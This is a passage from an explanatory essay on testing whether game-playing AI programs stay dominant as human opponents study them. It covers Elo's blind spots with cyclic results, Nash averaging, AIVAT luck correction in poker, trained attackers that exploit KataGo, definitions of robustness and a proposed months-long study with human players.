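
Ace makes such patterns harder to find by varying its shots. Its policy can aim left, right or down the middle with any of three kinds of spin, and the program samples from these nine combinations during a match. It also shows no visible reactions. Mayuka Taira, a professional who lost to it, said this kept her from sensing which shots it disliked. Hirano had the same difficulty but thought a man with a better serve or more power could break through its defense. The few results fit this opinion. Ace won at least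 75% of its matches in each session against a woman, while against the four men it won none, a third, half and all of its matches.

Some robots are much easier to plan around. In August 2026, the former tennis champion Zheng Jie played a humanoid robot built by the Chinese company Galbot. The robot could return ordinary shots, but it fell on its back when she hit it a high, looping ball and made it move from side to side (Global Times, *China's Galbot robot takes on tennis star Zheng Jie*, 2026).

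Most of these people had little time to develop a plan. Swift's opponents practiced on the track for a week, and all eight professionals in Ace's 2026 matches were new to the robot when they started. Only Shiomi returned in that series, and Ace's share of wins against Shiomi rose from three quarters of the matches to all of them. But Sony AI was training Ace on shots from its internal matches against professionals, so Shiomi may have faced a stronger version the second time. These results are therefore weak evidence about whether people could overcome the robot's advantages with months of practice against an unchanged copy.

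## Measuring whether dominance lasts

A test of whether a program's dominance lasts has to measure how its results change as opponents learn, so the opponents need months of practice against an unchanged copy. Nobody has given table tennis players that much practice against Ace, and few matches in other games have allowed anything similar.

### A curve instead of a score

Let W(t, n, a) be the share of games that a fixed version of a program wins against strong opponents who have studied it for time t, played n games against it and had access level a. Access can mean only playing the program, reading its game records, running their own copy, or querying the copy's network on any position. A program has lasting dominance if W stays high as t and n grow. Its dominance may last against people who can only play it but not against people who have a copy.

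Suppose program A wins 99% of its games in the first week and 60% after opponents have studied it for six months, while program B wins 90% throughout. A one-week match would favor A, although people find B much harder to learn to beat. Most matches measure the win rate only once, before opponents have had much time to adapt.

Averaging over many newcomers only gives a more precise estimate of the program's win rate before opponents adapt. Suppose 1,000 people play two games each and win 1% of them, while one other player finds a reliable way to beat the program and wins nine games out of ten. The program still wins 98.6% of all the games, but its 10% win rate against that one player better predicts how it will do once the method spreads. OpenAI Five's 99.4% win rate against the public has this problem. A study should therefore report its most successful players separately. Some of them will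 have been lucky, so they should play a fresh set of games before anyone relies on their scores.

### What a run of wins establishes

AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games, which puts a one-sided 95% upper limit of about 4.9% on its loss rate against similar opponents. If a program loses each game with probability p, the chance of 60 straight wins is (1 − p)^60, which equals 5% when p is about 4.9%. For any long run of n straight wins, the limit is about 3/n.

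Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the KataGo-based program, which gives a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of roughly 68% to 99.8% for the win rate. Wang and colleagues use the same kind of interval for their attackers. It excludes any win rate that would give less than a 2.5% chance of 14 or more wins, or less than a 2.5% chance of 14 or fewer.

Both calculations assume that the games are independent and that the chance of winning is the same in each. This assumption fails when players are learning, because their chances should improve from game to game. The calculations also apply only to opponents who play like those in the sample. If KataGo had beaten professionals in 10,000 straight games in 2021, the upper limit on its loss rate would have been 0.03%. But none of those games would have contained the cyclic attack, and an opponent using it would still have won almost every game against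 KataGo.

### Why Elo ratings hide cycles

Elo ratings, the standard measure of strength in chess and Go, give each player a single number. If players i and j have ratings r_i and r_j, the predicted probability that i wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400)).

A player rated 1,000 points below an opponent should win about 0.3% of their games. The cyclic attacker ranked as a beginner on a public server but beat KataGo 97% of the time. No pair of ratings for the attacker and KataGo is consistent with both facts.

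Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, show that Elo can describe a set of results exactly only if they contain no cyclic part. In rock-paper-scissors, all three moves get the same rating, so Elo predicts an even game every time. They found a real cycle among eight Go programs, including Zen and two early versions of AlphaGo (one with a value network and one with a policy network).

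| Pairing | Actual win rate | Elo's prediction | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-network AlphaGo against policy-network AlphaGo | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy-network AlphaGo against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value-network AlphaGo | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo ratings predicted the wrong favorite in two of the three pairings. The last column comes from a version of Elo that gives each program two extra numbers to describe which opponents it does unusually well or badly against.

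Elo can also fail without any cycle. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, Elo predicts that A will beat C 90% of the time, but the real figure might be 80%. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real-world games tend to be like this, with a clear order of strength but rating differences that do not add up.

The simplest remedy is to publish the whole payoff table, with a result for every pair of players. Nash averaging then summarizes the table without letting duplicates distort it. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time. The three are equally good, but if someone enters a second copy of C, B gets an extra easy opponent and A an extra hard one, so B's average rises and A's falls. Balduzzi and colleagues avoid this as follows:

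1. They convert each win rate p in the table to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which is zero for an even matchup.
2. They treat the table as a game in which two people each choose a player to represent them.
3. They find the equilibrium of that game, taking the most even mixture if there are several.
4. They score each player by its average log-odds against the mixture.

In the example, the mixture gives a third of the weight to A, a third to B and a sixth to each copy of C. All four score zero, as they should.

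In a table containing KataGo, a professional and the cyclic attacker, Nash averaging would also score all three at zero. Without the attacker, KataGo would rank alone at the top. The method can therefore show the effect of a known counter-strategy, but not of one missing from the table. Balduzzi and colleagues describe this limit as "garbage in, garbage out". They also warn that a tiny change in the results can make the equilibrium weights jump.

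*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) reports another drawback of Nash averaging, which is that some of its rankings are counter-intuitive. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) offers an alternative that, like Nash averaging, ignores duplicates, but that also works outside two-player zero-sum games.

### Taking luck out of poker results

Poker researchers need so many hands that luck can hide a real change in the curve. They can reduce the number by estimating how much luck affected each hand and subtracting it:

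adjusted result = actual result − sum over chance events of (estimated value after the event − average estimated value before it).

Suppose a player's position is worth 10 big blinds if the last card helps, which happens a quarter of the time, and −2 otherwise. Before the card, it is worth 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 2 = 1. If the card helps, the player was lucky by 9 big blinds, so the researchers subtract 9 from the player's result. If it doesn't, they add 3. These corrections average zero over many hands, so they don't favor either side. This is true even if the estimated values are poor, though better estimates remove more of the luck.

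A method called AIVAT also corrects for random choices by any player whose strategy the researchers know. The opponents could not see that player's cards and would have acted the same way whatever cards the player held, so one hand gives information about many others the player might have held. *AIVAT* (2016) reports that this cut the standard deviation to a third, so a match needs only about a tenth as many hands. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* found a similar reduction, 68%, in a test on a million self-play hands. In *PokerSkill* (2026), which tests language models at poker, 5,000 hands with AIVAT are about as precise as 150,000 without it.

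The correction can change who appears to have won. Pluribus lost chips overall in its 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, but after adjustment with AIVAT its reported result was a profit of 48 mbb a hand. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, accept that conclusion but use the same hands to show how the method can go wrong. After seeing the results, they chose estimated values that made the adjusted results vary as little as possible. All 14 players, including Pluribus, then appeared to win more than 2,000 mbb a hand, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. By choosing other values, they could make Pluribus look like a certain winner or a certain loser. Researchers should therefore set the estimated values before the match.

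With a tenfold reduction in sample size, confirming an edge of 0.05 big blinds a hand would take about 15,000 hands instead of 154,000. But players can't make the full correction themselves without knowing the program's strategy. If researchers gave them adjusted results every evening, the players would find weaknesses faster than they could in a normal match, so the study should count these results as extra access.

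### Training an attacker as a measurement

An approximate best response tests a program without human players. Timbers and colleagues fix the program's policy, which turns the game into a problem for a single learner, and train an attacker to win as much as possible. The attacker's search resembles the one Wang's team used against KataGo, using the program's own policy to simulate the program's replies. In games with hidden information, the attacker also calculates how likely each hidden hand is, given how the program has played, and draws one at random for each pass down the search tree. As with local best response, the attacker's winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

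Timbers and colleagues first tested their method on seven small games where they could calculate an exact best response. Against near-equilibrium strategies, their attacker won between 94.9% and 99.9% of what that best response would have won. It did less well in no-limit poker, where it won 1,259 mbb a hand from a reconstruction of the program Slumbot. The much simpler local best response had won 3,763 from the original, but only when its designers made it check or call in the first two rounds. When it could bet in every round, it won 763. Each result is a valid lower bound on how much the attacked program can lose, but the bounds differ by a factor of about five.

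In Go, the researchers attacked two versions of AlphaZero that differed in how they learned to estimate values. One version won about 77% of the games between them, but the attacker won about 40% of its games against that version and only 20% against the other. A developer who chose between them by head-to-head results alone would have kept the more exploitable version.

The attacker improved greatly when it trained first against AlphaZero with one simulation per move and then with gradually more, up to 800. Timbers and colleagues report results of around 90%. Wang and colleagues, citing the same experiment, give 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% with 800 simulations. By either account, the better training schedule exposed a much larger weakness in the same kind of program.

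An attack that fails may need only a different starting point or more time. Tseng and colleagues report that an attacker starting from KataGo's own network made no progress in 50 million training steps, while one starting from random weights eventually won almost every game. But even the second attacker improved little for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a method that worked against deep search, so researchers can't tell from a flat training curve whether such a jump is coming.

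Researchers could learn more from a failed search for exploits by running the same search on a program with a known weakness. If the search found the cyclic attack on the 2022 KataGo from several starting points but found nothing in a newer version, even with ten times the computing, the newer version would probably be harder to exploit. If the search also missed the known weakness, its failure against the newer version would be almost no evidence that the newer version was harder to exploit.

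### Three definitions of robustness

Exploitability does not show how hard a weakness is to find or whether a person would have avoided the mistake. Tseng and colleagues therefore define robustness in three ways:

- **Human robustness:** Imagine an observer who knows everything and may hand one of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The program is robust if the observer can never find a moment when the person would consistently and deliberately do much better.
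- **Training-compute robustness:** This is the least computing needed to train an attacker that beats the program at a chosen rate, while using no more computing per move than the program does.
- **Inference-compute robustness:** This is how quickly the program's win rate against an attacker rises as the program gets more computing during play.

The word "deliberately" in the human definition excludes lucky habits. Some beginners rush to capture stones that are already lost, which wastes moves but may stop a ring attack. They would lose that protection as they improved. None of the defended Go programs meets the human standard, because an amateur could stop every ring attack that beat them.

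A successful attack sets only an upper limit on training-compute robustness, because someone may find an attack that needs less compute. One attacker beat KataGo's May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 visits. Training that attacker and the earlier ones it was developed from took about 9% as much compute as training KataGo, so KataGo's robustness at the 50% level is at most about 9% of its training compute.

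Tseng and colleagues judge a program's inference-compute robustness by first measuring how quickly it pulls ahead of a copy of itself as its search increases and the copy's stays fixed. If extra search helps it much less against an attacker, the program lacks this kind of robustness. None of the defended programs was very robust in this sense against the strongest ring attacks. Giving the May 2024 network 16 times as much search lowered the attacker's win rate only from 75% to 56%.

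A program can meet one definition and fail the others. The gift attack took 6% as much compute as training KataGo and relied on a mistake any amateur would avoid, but a moderate amount of extra search stopped it. None of the three definitions measures how often people would win after studying the program, since a machine's attack may be too precise for them to copy.

### A fair study with human players

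To estimate the curve, researchers would have to watch the same people learn to play against the same program. A study of a Go engine might work as follows:

1. The researchers fix the program's version, hardware and visits per move for the whole study.
2. They recruit 12 teams of five strong players and assign them at random to three groups of four teams. One group may only play the program, another also gets a copy to run at home, and the third gets the copy and the game records of a trained attacker.
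3. Each team plays 20 test games before it begins practicing.
4. The teams practice for six months. Members share notes within the team, and every team in a group has the same access and practice time.
5. Each team plays 20 more test games after one week, one month, three months and six months.
6. Players receive a wage for practicing and a bonus for each test win, which the team divides equally.
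7. The study ends after the planned number of games, whatever the results.

Dividing the bonus equally gives players a reason to share discoveries. But sharing also means that the results of five teammates are not independent, so the researchers should compare teams rather than individual players. They therefore need several teams in each group.

The fixed ending prevents the common error of stopping as soon as a result looks significant. If researchers checked at all five test points and stopped at the first result significant at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm would rise to about 14%. Isolated successes would also need checking. A team with a 5% chance of winning each game would win five or more out of 20 in about one set in 400, so the chance of seeing this at least once in the study's 60 sets is about one in seven. When a team seems to have found a method that works, another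 member should try it in 20 new games.

The group with the attacker's records needs separate treatment because it shows whether people can use a weakness that a machine has found, while the other two groups show whether people can find one themselves. Without this group, KataGo would have looked safe from 2019 until late 2022.

Even if nobody in the study found a weakness, considerable doubt would remain. The two groups without the attacker's records would contribute 40 players for six months, or 240 person-months. By the 3/n rule, the upper limit on the discovery rate would be about 1.25% per person-month, and it would be higher if we accounted for teamwork, since teammates' results aren't independent. At a rate of 1.25%, 1,000 people studying the program would make about 12 discoveries a month.

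### How actual matches compare

Several matches had some of these features, but none had all of them.

| Match | Fixed version | Time to study it | Copy for practice | Amount of play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kramnik against Deep Fritz, 2006 | Nearly | More than a month | Yes | 6 games |
| Four professionals against Libratus, 2017 | No | 20 days | No | 120,000 hands |
| Public against OpenAI Five, 2019 | Yes | 4 days | No | 7,257 games |
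| Niemeijer against Ataraxos, published 2025 | Yes | 3 weeks | No | 20 games |

Kramnik had the best access to the program he faced, but six games are too few to show a trend. Libratus's opponents shared notes and played plenty of hands, but the program changed each night, so the match tested the program and its repairs together.

Among recent studies, the Ataraxos match comes closest to the design, and it included a bonus for each win. Niemeijer won one of 20 games, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.1% to 25% for his win rate. The total alone does not show whether he improved. His two Barrage series add 100 games, but Ataraxos gained search between the two series, so they do not form a single curve. Shin's 2026 match against KataGo had only three games and a two-stone handicap.

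Pelrine's attempts to copy the newer attacks on KataGo resemble those of the group with the attacker's records. Tseng and colleagues report both his failures and his wins. But he was one of the researchers, he played alone, and nobody set the number of attempts in advance. One win after more than 20 attempts suggests a win rate below 5%, although he may have been much more likely to win by the end than at the start.

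Tseng and colleagues tested their transformer to estimate its ordinary strength, not whether its dominance would last. It played 1,000 ranked games on the KGS server, mostly against people who received a handicap, and reached ninth place. After Ryan Li beat it with Mi's flying dagger, the researchers asked him to avoid that opening in his next game, which he lost. The request was sensible for their purpose, but a test of lasting dominance should have let Li play the opening again.

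No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to combine an unchanging program, months of practice, several independent teams and a group with machine-found attacks. KataGo would be a practical choice for the first such study, because anyone can download a version that stays unchanged, and records of several successful attacks are already public.
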